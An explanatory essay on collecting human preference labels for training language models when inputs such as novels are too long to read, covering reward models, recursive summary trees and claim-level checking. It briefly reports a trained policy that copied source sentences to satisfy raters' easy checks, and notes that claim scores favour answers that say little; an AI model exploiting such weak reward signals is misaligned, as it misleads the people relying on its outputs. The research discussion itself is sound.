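# Human feedback when the input is too long for any rater to read

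## What a preference label is, and why long inputs make it hard to obtain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI models on people's judgments of what the models produce. A person reads an input (a question, a conversation, or a document) and two responses from a language model, then records which response is better. Developers gather thousands of these records, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to train the first.

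The procedure assumes that the rater has read the input. That is a safe assumption for a three-line question, but it is usually false for a novel, a folder of contracts or a day of video footage. The rater then has to judge from a partial substitute, such as an excerpt, a summary or another model's account. Whether such judgments are still fit to train on depends on how often they are wrong and in which direction.

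### From a judgment to a trained model

A rater is a person whom developers pay to judge model outputs. A preference label records which of two answers to the same input the rater judged better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical modern collection from the chip maker Nvidia. It contains 40,476 pairs of replies. More than 6,400 raters took part, and three to five of them judged each pair. A rater read the conversation so far and two candidate replies, graded them on a scale from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. Raters could search the web but could not use language models. Commercial collections work similarly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes vendors who deliver labels in weekly batches, and counts a contract of about $500,000 among the smaller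 ones. He also points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

A reward model turns these records into a score. It takes an input and an answer and returns one number, and developers fit it so that the numbers predict the labels. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Give every answer a hidden strength p, a positive number, and suppose that a judge prefers answer a to answer b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Now write each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number at all, and divide top and bottom by e^r(a). The result is

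P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 and equals one half at zero. Only the difference between the scores counts: adding ten to all of them changes no prediction. To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the collected labels as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimizing the average of

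loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model currently gives answer a 1.5 and answer b 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers a is 0.73. If the label favors a, the loss is 0.31 and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the label favors b, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly. This loss is the same whether the rater preferred b for a good reason or never reached the chapter that shows a to be right.

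The policy is the model that developers train to produce answers that score well. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with posts from the forum Reddit. They released 64,832 comparisons between short summaries, having fitted reward models with the loss above. They then had the policy write summaries, scored each one, and adjusted the policy by reinforcement learning so that high-scoring summaries became more probable. The full reward for a summary y of a post x was

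R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability of that summary under the policy and π₀(y|x) its probability before reinforcement learning began. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting. With β at 0.05, the value in their main runs, a summary whose probability has risen a thousandfold loses about 0.35 points. The penalty keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the reward model's scores can still be trusted. It worked well: raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

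### Where length enters

The replies in a pair are rarely long. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on raters' screens and had them uncover it with the mouse, to record what each rater read. The two replies averaged 142 and 130 words and the prompt averaged 84, after the researchers had dropped the longest tenth of the items to reduce the raters' workload. Even at that length, raters often skipped the ends of replies, especially in the reply they later rejected. Wang and colleagues capped their conversations at 2,000 words.

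Current models accept far more than that. Anthropic lists a context window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. A context window is the most text a model can take in at once, and a token is a word or a piece of one. *AIStory Tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, so 240 is a fair round figure.

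| Text | Words | Time at 240 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Average prompt in de Langis and colleagues | 84 | 21 seconds |
| Average pair of replies in the same study | 272 | 1 minute 8 seconds |
| Longest conversation in Wang and colleagues | 2,000 | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| One million tokens | 750,000 | 52 hours |

The last figure is approximate. Most adults read non-fiction at about 175 to 300 words a minute, so a million tokens would take 42 to 71 hours. Models also split text into tokens differently. *Claude Context Window*, a guide from a software vendor, estimates that a million tokens hold only about 555,000 words for recent Claude models, which would take about 39 hours to read. One reader would therefore need about a working week or more for the input, plus a minute or so for the two answers. Ten hours of footage likewise take ten hours to watch unless the rater speeds up the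 playback.

A rater can, though, read an input once and then label many pairs of answers about it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed raters four answers at a time to spread the effort of reading the prompt, even though their inputs were only a few hundred words long. If a rater read a million-token input and then judged a hundred pairs about it, the reading would come to 31 minutes per label. A collection the size of Stiennon and colleagues' would still need about 34,000 hours of reading, or 17 years of full-time work, and it would cover only some 650 different inputs. Using a new input for every pair would increase the reading to 3.4 million hours. A rater who judged a hundred pairs about one input would also be working from memory by the last pair, on a text begun more than a week earlier.

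Developers have mostly chosen not to collect human labels on long inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls human annotation of long examples "largely impractical", and Meta used model-generated data instead. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates questions and answers about documents of up to 512,000 tokens.

### Two errors a rater can miss

An answer about a long input can be unfaithful, meaning it says something the input does not support, or it can have an omission, meaning it leaves out something important. In part of their evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues had raters score these two problems separately on seven-point scales. A summary that added anything to the original post, however small, could score at most 5 for "accuracy", and a summary that lacked one important piece of information scored 4 for "coverage". A preference label has no separate scales, so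 the rater has to weigh an invention in one answer against an omission in the other to make a single choice.

Unfaithful statements are the easier of the two to catch from part of the input, because the rater knows from the statement what to look for. If a summary of a 900-page inquiry report includes the claim that an engineer warned the board in March, a rater can search for the engineer's name, and one passage that dates the warning to June is enough to prove the claim wrong. An invented claim is harder to catch than a distorted one, because the rater has to rule out the whole report to show that nothing supports it, but they can still search for the name.

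If the same summary fails to mention that the board later destroyed the warning, nothing in the summary leads the rater to that fact. A rater with an excerpt will learn of it only if the excerpt happens to contain it. If the report mentions it once and the rater reads a random 5% of the text, the chance is 5%. If five scattered passages mention it, each with an independent 5% chance of being read, the chance of seeing at least one is still only 23%. Even a rater who sees the passage may not recognize its importance, because that depends on the rest of the text. For example, a clerk's note about a missing file looks trivial to anyone who has not read what was in the file.

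Comparing two answers helps a rater notice an omission only if one answer includes what the other leaves out. A rater who sees the destroyed warning mentioned in just one answer can check the input for it, but if both answers leave it out, the rater's choice between them can't reflect the omission.

Even when inputs are short, raters may focus on what is easy to check and neglect what is hard to check. Ziegler and colleagues cut their Reddit posts and news articles to 500 tokens and told raters to penalize inaccuracy. The resulting policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Copying kept its summaries mostly accurate, and by the researchers' own count, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries stated only what the source supported. Raters also preferred its output to the human-written Reddit summaries on 96% of posts, which the researchers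 took as a sign that raters were not judging the quality they were meant to judge. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that some raters looked mainly for copied sentences because that check is quick.

### Accurate labels and agreeing raters

A gold label is the best available judgment of a pair, usually from people who have read the whole input without a time limit. Label accuracy is how often a label matches the gold label. Agreement is how often raters' labels match each other, and it is easier to measure because it doesn't require gold labels.

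Agreement among raters who have read only part of the input can be a poor measure of their accuracy. If every rater sees the same excerpt, and it points to the worse answer in 30% of pairs, raters who follow it always agree with each other but are right only 70% of the time. Raters who instead err independently on 30% of pairs, through lapses of attention, are just as accurate but agree on only 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). Judged by agreement, the misled raters look much better, even though voting can't correct their errors. A majority of three independent raters is right 78% of the time, while a majority of three misled raters is still right only 70% of the time.

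Measurements show some of both private and shared error. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, so part of the error was private and averaged out. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four Reddit summaries, where chance agreement would be 25%. Raters agreed with each other 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time. We would expect this pattern if raters share a habit that the researchers lack. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on 100 queries and the figures that involve researchers have an error of about five points.

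Even the experts who provide gold labels disagree with each other. In Stiennon et al., researchers comparing summaries of posts that anyone can read in two minutes agreed only 73% of the time on one set of pairs, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. An accuracy of 75% against a single expert's choice may therefore be close to the highest possible on some tasks.

Published agreement figures also depend on how much data the researchers discarded. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They computed it after keeping the three closest labels for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. De Langis and colleagues, who discarded very little, report 0.25 on a related measure. The raters and the statistics also differ, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but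 the higher figure is weak evidence of how often raters agree before filtering.

### Routes to a label

Three methods proposed in 2018 were meant for tasks that people cannot judge directly. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of a model. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. In recursive reward modeling, models trained on easier judgments help people make harder ones. Ziegler and colleagues described their own experiments as a step towards such methods.

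Researchers and developers have since tried several ways of getting a label when the rater will not read or watch the whole input:

- splitting a book into a tree of small summarizing steps and rating one step at a time, a scheme whose developers also measured what reading a whole book costs;
- breaking an answer into atomic claims, single statements worded so that a rater can check each one alone;
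- giving the rater a partial view of the text, such as an excerpt, some quotations or a few minutes of access;
- adding a model-written aid, such as a critique, a piece of evidence or a verdict;
- having two models argue over a text that the judge has not read;
- replacing the rater with a model judge, or training on labels for short inputs and relying on them to carry over to long ones;
- for video, rating from captions, still frames or short clips.

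## Recursive summary trees: rating one small step at a time

A rater who has no time to read a book can still read two pages of it, and Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this fact to design the training scheme in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarized a novel passage by passage, then summarized the summaries until one summary of the whole book remained. The raters who supplied the training labels compared two summaries produced at a single step, checking them against roughly 450 to 1,000 words of text. The researchers describe the scheme as a simplified form of amplification, because a fixed program divides the task and the model only has to learn to summarize.

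### Building the tree

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so the researchers had to split up a novel because it was too long for the model as well as the rater. Their procedure is recursive. If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly. If it is longer, the program divides it into parts of similar length, preferably at chapter ends or blank lines, and applies the same procedure to each part. It then joins the summaries and has the model summarize the joined text.

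The steps form a tree. A leaf task is to summarize a passage of the original book, and a composition task is to summarize a set of earlier summaries. A node's height is its distance from the leaves, and the root produces the summary of the whole book. The average book had about 200 leaves and 20 nodes at height 1, and trees usually reached height 3. The other figures below follow from the researchers' limits on summary length and on how many summaries to join.

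| Height | Summaries | Input to each | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 20 | 10 leaf summaries, up to 1,280 tokens | 192 tokens |
| 2 | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries, up to 1,344 tokens | 384 tokens |
| 3 (root) | 1 | 3 summaries, up to 1,152 tokens | 384 tokens |

A book of 120,000 tokens, or about 90,000 words, thus takes 224 summaries. The last one is at most about 290 words long, roughly a three-hundredth of the book. (At height 1 the researchers joined between 10 and 13 summaries; ten makes the numbers come out evenly here.)

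A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as would fit. At a leaf, the passage and its summary left room for about 1,300 tokens, enough for about ten full-length leaf summaries. When the model summarized passage 101, it could see summaries going back to about passage 91. If passage 40 explained why two characters hate each other, the model could not see that explanation.

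### A label at one node

Suppose the researchers want a label for the fifth node at height 1. They run their best existing model on the ten passages beneath it and join the ten summaries. The model in training writes two summaries of the joined text, and a rater reads that text and picks the better summary. The researchers asked raters to weigh coverage, accuracy and coherence, and higher in the tree also abstraction, which meant describing larger arcs instead of listing events.

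Raters also had to take length into account, choosing the summary that made better use of the tokens it contained. A 100-token summary, for example, was judged on how well it used 100 tokens. Without this rule, raters might have favored longer summaries because they contain more, and the policy would have learned to write up to the limit.

Training then followed the method of Stiennon and colleagues. Summarizing summaries looks much like any other summarizing task, so the researchers could train one model for all heights of the tree.

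At a leaf, the rater checks the two candidates against the author's own words, but at every node above, the rater checks them against text that a model wrote. The researchers told raters to consider only that direct input and to ignore the stretch of the book behind it. This kept the job short, but it meant that raters labeled a summary accurate if it matched its input, even if it misstated the book. If one of the ten leaf summaries contains a mistake, a height-1 summary that repeats the mistake still counts as accurate.

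Reinforcement learning also worked one node at a time. The researchers had labels only on individual nodes, so they rewarded each summary using the reward model's score for that summary alone. If a leaf summary omits a clue that the ending depends on, a bad root summary therefore doesn't lower the leaf's reward. The researchers could in principle have scored the root and passed that score down, but each leaf's reward would then have depended mostly on the other 223 summaries.

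*MaxIM* (2026) identifies a danger in rewarding a summary for its later usefulness. It analyzes a model that keeps a running summary of a long history and earns reward when the summary helps to predict a later target. Many different summaries can lead to the same correct prediction, so this reward alone can teach the model to write plausible text that correlates with the target but has no basis in the history. The paper proposes a second reward for how strongly each new summary depends on its immediate input, meaning the previous summary and the newest material. This resembles what the raters at OpenAI did by hand and has the same limitation, because any error in the previous summary is part of the immediate input.

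### What a label costs

Wu and colleagues found that raters took about 2.5 minutes to read a leaf passage and 1.5 minutes to judge one comparison, so a single label took 4 minutes. To get more labels from each reading, they typically had the rater compare three summaries of the same passage in all three pairings. By those figures, reading the passage and making all three comparisons would take 2.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 7 minutes, or 2.3 minutes per label. The measured time was 1.8 minutes per label.

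Three labels obtained this way carry slightly less information than three separate ones, because a consistent rater who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. There are six ways to rank three summaries, so a consistent rater's labels carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits instead of 3.

Instead of comparing summaries, raters could write their own for the policy to imitate. Writing one for a leaf took 6.5 minutes, including reading time, and a comparison took about a third as long. In an experiment with a smaller model on the opening passages, 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons produced a clearly better policy than 20,000 written summaries.

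Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book, and more than another hour to write a summary. That is over 50 times as long as one task in the tree. The researchers estimate that the time spent on 100,000 labels and written summaries would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 whole books.

The comparison somewhat overstates the tree's advantage. A rater who has read a book once can give many labels, and each one concerns what the researchers wanted, a good summary of the book. Most labels in a tree concern a passage of 450 words. Whether 50 such labels are worth more than one label on a whole book depends on how well skill at the small steps produces a good final summary, which only a test on whole books can show.

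### The test on forty new books

For that test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two raters read each book in full and wrote a summary. They then scored the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7.

These scores are the study's gold labels, but they are not perfectly reliable. After 12 hours of reading each, the two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better. If their errors were independent, each reader would be right about 89% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80).

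The best version of the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6 out of 7 on over 5% of its summaries and 5 on over 15%. Raters sometimes gave human-written summaries the same scores, but on average the human summaries were much better. Reinforcement learning helped, since the same model scored significantly lower when it had only imitated written summaries.

The researchers also trained one version only on labels from the first subtree, meaning the first node at height 1 and the leaves beneath it, which cover the opening 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of a book. On whole books, this version did about as well as one trained on labels from the full tree. The last model they trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

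An optimistic explanation is that summarizing is much the same skill everywhere in a book, so labels from the opening pages are enough. A less optimistic one is that labels from the upper nodes were too noisy to teach anything more. There is some evidence of noise, since raters agreed less often when they found the input summaries less coherent, and those summaries got worse towards the root. The researchers also suspected their own choices. Only about a third of the tasks in full-tree training were leaves, although leaves make up about nine tenths of a tree, and the researchers had done little tuning on the largest model. They could not explain the final drop and did not rule out a bug. Labels on upper nodes added nothing measurable here, but the result is poor evidence that they are useless in general.

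### Errors that node labels cannot catch

Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step. The researchers attribute this to errors accumulating in the final summary from every level below it.

Mixed-up characters were the most common complaint. In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost, while her friend Mo survives. In one of the model's summaries, Mo dies in the crash but appears at a wedding in the last paragraph. The same summary, which scored 2 out of 7, describes Vance, the boyfriend of Finn's sister, as a brother of Finn's brother Oz. The researchers blame misread pronouns and long dialogues, and think that joining summaries probably made the problem worse. When a passage is in the first person, the 600 tokens the model sees may not include the narrator's name.

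Raters also found that the model dwelt on early material and often missed the point of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. Randomly moving the boundaries between passages also changed the final summaries considerably.

A tree can produce a false summary even if every rater does the job correctly. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model's summary said he was asking to marry her. A rater who saw only that passage could reasonably accept this. Suppose, going beyond what the researchers report, that this leaf summary goes up the tree. At height 1, a rater compares two candidates, one with the proposal and one without. A marriage proposal is the most important event in the input, so the rater rightly prefers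 the candidate that includes it. If a third candidate mentioned a dance, the rater would have to mark it as inaccurate. The same thing happens at height 2 and at the root, so the summary of the novel contains a proposal that never took place, even though all four raters followed their instructions.

Omissions accumulate as summaries are summarized again. Suppose, for illustration, that an important detail has a 0.7 chance of surviving each summary. In a tree of height 3, it has to survive four summaries, so its chance of reaching the root is 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. For the detail to reach the root 70% of the time, each step would have to keep it about 91% of the time. Once a step drops the detail, raters above that step can't notice the omission, because the detail is no longer in their input.

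When a summary leaves out something important to the book, the rater checking that step may not notice. Wu and colleagues give the example of a growing resentment that shows only in small signs throughout a book. Each sign is too slight for a chapter summary, so a rater who checks one passage is right to accept its omission, and the novel's main theme is lost even though every label is correct. Mysteries have the same problem when an early detail turns out to matter only at the end.

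One of their side experiments suggests how much detail the trees lose. They checked the text at the root for answers to 100 questions about books and film scripts, and found 10 correct answers. When they ran the trees again with the question included at every step, they found 29. The sample was small, the researchers marked the answers themselves, and some of the questions seemed to belong to other texts. Still, the model could evidently have kept much of what the ordinary trees lost if its input at the leaves had indicated which details would matter.

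Some evidence also suggests that invented facts spread less than this argument implies. *RAPTOR* (2024) describes a search system that builds summary trees with GPT-3.5, and reports a manual check of 150 nodes. Six of them, or 4%, contained something the text did not support, and none of the six errors had carried over into the nodes above. Six cases are very few, though. Even if 39% of inventions carried over, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in six. The errors were also minor, such as wrongly making two characters sisters. A tree that shrinks a book three-hundredfold drops most small details, whether true or invented. An invented death or proposal is more likely to reach the root, because each summary is meant to keep major events.

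### Letting raters consult the book

Wu and colleagues saw the problem and described a remedy in which raters would judge each summary against the part of the book it is supposed to cover. The lower-level summaries would only be an aid, and the rater could check the original text when they were confusing or contradicted each other. A rater labeling the root summary would then be judging it against the book itself.

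The researchers gave three reasons for not letting raters refer back to the book. Their models' context window was too short for them to do the same, the change would have complicated the software, and it would have made the raters' task somewhat harder. Raters still saw some extra text by accident, because they worked through the leaves of the opening passages in order and so had read more of the original than the model had. The researchers listed this among their mistakes because rater and model were no longer doing the same task.

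The tree makes some of the checking quick. To check a doubtful statement in the root summary of the 120,000-token book above, a rater can read the three summaries below the root, pick the one that contains the statement, read the seven summaries below that, then ten leaf summaries, and finally one passage of the book. This is at most about 4,400 tokens, or 14 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute, whereas the book takes 12 hours. In the *Pride and Prejudice* case, the search would end at the same ambiguous passage that misled the model, so the rater would also have to read the pages around it. A rater can't trace an omission this way, because there is no statement to start from.

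In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) later tried a similar remedy on the model's side, using Meta's Llama 3.1 to summarize novels and court documents of over 100,000 tokens. At each merging step, some versions of their system received sentences from the original text alongside the summaries. They then broke the summaries of one novel into single claims and checked these against the book. With ordinary merging, 59.1% of the claims were correct, compared with 72.7% with the best form of added text. These percentages would fit summaries of 22 claims each, in which case the difference would be three claims. Added text also scored higher in automatic comparisons with expert-written summaries of 194 novels, at 45.6 against 42.2.

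When the original sentences replaced the summaries instead of being added to them, only 48.8% of the claims about that novel were correct, and the system tended to focus on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. A rater who consulted scattered original sentences without the summaries might make similar mistakes, though the study did not involve raters.

### Later measurements of merging

Since 2021 most researchers have kept the tree but replaced the training with instructions to a strong model to summarize the pieces and then merge the summaries. *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with incremental updating, in which the model reads a book piece by piece and revises one running summary. The comparison used 100 recently published books averaging 190,000 tokens. Four annotators read GPT-4's summaries, but not the books, and marked every place that confused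 them. They marked 353 problems in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. In both, the most common problem was a person or thing mentioned without the necessary background.

Chang and colleagues then automated the check, with GPT-4 in the annotators' place, and computed the percentage of sentences with no such problem.

| Model and size of the pieces | Merging | Incremental updating |
|---|---|---|
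| GPT-4, 2,048 tokens | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| Claude 2, 2,048 tokens | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2, 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 |

At 2,048 tokens an average book falls into 93 pieces, and at 88,000 into three. Merging 93 pieces gave summaries just as coherent as merging three, which might look like evidence that errors do not accumulate. But the score measures only whether a summary makes sense to someone who hasn't read the book. The false proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* would pass. Chang and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, though they saw errors of fact from every setup they examined. (FABLES, a later study that did measure it, also used merged summaries; it belongs with the checking of single claims.)

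The same annotators directly compared GPT-4's merged and updated summaries. For level of detail, they preferred the updated summary 83% of the time and the merged one 11% of the time, but overall they slightly favored the merged one, 54% to 44%. They could see when a summary lacked detail, but because they had not read the books, they could not tell which important events were missing.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the sources of loss. They compare the score of a split-and-merge system with that of an ideal answer and write the ratio as a product:

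ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(pieces)

The first factor reflects what is lost by cutting the text at all, even if the notes on each piece and the merging are as good as possible. The second reflects what the actual merging step loses when it has ideal notes, and the third reflects the further loss from errors in the actual notes. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, multiplying the factors gives about 65% of the ideal score. Better notes and better merging could raise that to at most 80%.

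Labels on leaf nodes improve the notes, and labels on higher nodes improve the merging. No label on a single step can raise the first factor, because the loss comes from how the researchers divided the task. The slow resentment and the clue in the mystery are lost this way.

Xu and colleagues tested several 2024 models, including GPT-4o, on 128,000-token inputs. Splitting the text generally worked as well as or better than processing it in one pass when the task was to find a number in a list, answer questions or summarize. It worked badly when the model had to infer characters from dialogue, a task that depends on evidence from throughout the text. The evidence is weakest for summaries, because the researchers scored them by word overlap with a reference summary, and the best scores they list range from 0.15 to 0.29 out of 1.

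Other measurements are mixed. The system in *NexusSum* (2025), which splits stories and repeatedly compresses them, outscored earlier systems on a standard collection of books, again by similarity to reference summaries. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that information drifts when models repeatedly process their own output, though it mainly tested chains of translations. The drift shrank when sampling was less random and instructions were stricter. Unlike the 2021 test, neither study had people who had read the whole books judge the results.

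### What longer context windows have changed

Current models can process most novels whole, so developers no longer need a tree to summarize them. This avoids errors from merging summaries, but the resulting summaries have other faults.

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, entire novels of about 100,000 tokens and asked questions about particular passages. The models recalled general themes better than specific facts, and their performance also varied with the passage's position in the book. Merging summaries is therefore not the only cause of lost detail.

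Newer models with longer windows still emphasize different parts of a book than human readers do. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarize 150 older novels of up to 488,000 tokens, and used a program to match each summary sentence to the chapters it describes. Compared with Wikipedia's plot summaries, the models put too much weight on endings. The trees of 2021 dwelt on beginnings instead. Wikipedia's editors are only one standard of what matters in a novel, and the program made some matching errors. But Chang and colleagues had already noticed an emphasis on endings in Claude 2, which left out the whole first generation of a family saga when given 88,000 tokens per piece.

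Famous books make such tests hard to interpret, because a model may summarize them from memory. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized well-known books both from the full text and from the title alone. Model judges usually preferred the summaries based on the text, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others they often preferred the ones from memory. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their own model a Harry Potter book with many of the names changed, and it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. Labels on summaries of famous books may therefore reward memory instead of careful reading, which is a reason to collect labels on new or obscure texts.

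Invented content also remains a problem. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect false statements in summaries of novels, at four lengths from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its developers found that current models still have difficulty with the task. To build the test, the developers used a small summary tree themselves. For each section of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, one annotator drafted a summary and two others revised it. The developers then joined these summaries into a reference for the longer text. Because people wrote and checked every section summary, this tree is much less likely to contain invented facts than the 2021 tree, but it can still omit details that seemed unimportant within a single section.

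Long context windows have also removed the first obstacle to the remedy that Wu and colleagues described, because a policy or reward model can now refer to the original book at every step. A rater, however, still needs 12 hours to read it. Longer windows have in one respect made the rater's job harder, because a model that reads a book in one pass produces no intermediate summaries. Without these small steps to rate, the rater has to judge the final summary against the entire book.

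Deng and colleagues kept the judging task small even though the model reads the whole novel. Each question concerns one passage of about 4,000 tokens, and the judge checks the answer against facts drawn from that passage. Their judge, GPT-4o, agreed with experts over 90% of the time, more often than crowd workers did. A human rater could judge answers the same way, with about 12 minutes of reading per passage. Such a label shows whether the model found and understood one part of the book, but not whether a summary of the whole book includes the right things, because each question directs the model to a passage someone else has already chosen.

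## Checking a long answer claim by claim

Developers can also split up the answer instead of the input. Even when the input is a novel, the answer is usually only a few hundred words long, and a model can split it into atomic claims, single statements that a rater can check one at a time. This avoids a problem with summary trees, where raters work from summaries that may already be wrong. But someone still has to find the passages that support or contradict each claim, which for many claims is hard without having read the book.

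### From claims to a preference label

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the main human test of this method on whole books. The researchers first had GPT-4 extract the claims from each summary. Each claim had to make sense on its own, with names instead of pronouns and, where possible, the relevant time, place and cause. A summary of Rebecca Ross's novel *Divine Rivals* became 22 claims, such as "Iris Winnow befriends fellow correspondent Attie in Avalon Bluff." The researchers compared 100 claims with the summaries they came from and found nothing added or distorted. In a separate check of 20 summaries, they found that GPT-4 had left out 3.8% of the sentences, mostly generic remarks about intrigue and danger.

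A rater then checks each claim against the book. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, combine the verdicts by counting a supported unit as 1 and an unsupported one as 0 and taking the average:

score = supported claims / all claims

To get a preference label, a developer computes this score for two answers and records the higher-scoring one as better. Kim and colleagues did not take this last step, but they suggest taking it once models can check claims reliably.

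One reason to check each claim separately is that raters who give a single verdict on a whole summary tend to let individual errors pass. Researchers usually count a summary as faithful only if every sentence in it is. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared human verdicts on whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five fairly small language models. On two of four collections, the human labels tracked the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than they tracked the strict rule, whichever model gave the verdicts. On the other two, this held for three of the five models. A reviewer checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labeled faithful, and confirmed errors in 61 of them.

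Claim scores have their own bias, towards answers that say little. Suppose a model writes two summaries of the 900-page inquiry report from earlier, in which an engineer warns the board in June and the board later destroys the warning.

| | Short summary | Fuller summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 20 |
| Supported claims | 5 | 18 |
| Score | 100% | 90% |
| Mentions the destroyed warning | no | yes |

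If the two errors are wrong dates for routine meetings, most readers would want the fuller summary, but the label favors the short one, as does the strict rule. Counting supported claims favors the fuller summary by 18 to 5, but a policy could then raise its score by adding trivial true statements. A compromise is to subtract a penalty λ for each unsupported claim. The fuller summary then scores 18 − 2λ and beats the short one's 5 as long as λ is below 6.5. A penalty that small would be too lenient if the two errors were an invented death and bribe. All these formulas give every claim equal weight, and Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some units matter more.

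The score also depends on how finely the extracting model splits a text. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six models extracted claims from articles, with averages ranging from 14 to 22 claims per article. One false detail lowers the score by 7 points in a list of 14 claims and by less than 5 in a list of 22, so the same model should extract the claims from both answers in a pair.

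### Raters who had already read the book

Kim and colleagues avoided paying people to read novels by finding people who had already read them for pleasure. They recruited 14 native English speakers on the freelance site Upwork who reported having read recent books, and bought copies of 26 of those books. The books averaged 121,000 tokens. Nearly all had come out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have memorized them.

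Five models each summarized the books by merging summaries of smaller pieces. The 130 resulting summaries contained 3,158 claims. A rater marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partially supported or impossible to verify, explained the choice, and quoted evidence where there was any. Raters could search the full text, and they also commented on each summary as a whole. A rater spent about 11 hours on one book and its five summaries, and was paid $200.

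This comes to about five and a half minutes and $1.65 per claim. Five summaries of a book form ten pairs, so if the researchers had turned the scores into preference labels, each label would have taken 66 minutes and cost $20. Wu and colleagues measured 1.8 minutes per label at the leaves of their tree. The $20 also doesn't cover reading the book, which the raters had done at their own expense.

The verdicts were fairly reliable. For two of the books, a second reader agreed with the first on 91.3% of 115 claims, but because most claims were true, two raters would have agreed on about 77% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62. Individual raters were very consistent. When a claim from the first summary reappeared in different words in the last, they gave it the same label in all 46 cases examined.

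The researchers classified 205 of the unfaithful claims and found that 38.6% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship and 31.5% misreported an event. Most of the others concerned causes, characters' thoughts, or the book as a whole. In one summary of R. F. Kuang's *Yellowface*, a dead writer's mother confronts the narrator over a stolen manuscript, a confrontation that never happens in the novel.

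Raters could refute 36.8% of these claims directly from the text. In one summary, for example, a character named Maggie has a "brief affair" with a doctor, but the book states that they are married. Refuting 50.2% of the claims required indirect reasoning. One rater rejected the claim that a character named Dean stirs up tension with Fawn, a palace server, because the scene only showed someone being protective of another character and nothing in the book implied tension. Someone who searched for Fawn's name would find the scene but could easily misread it without knowing the characters.

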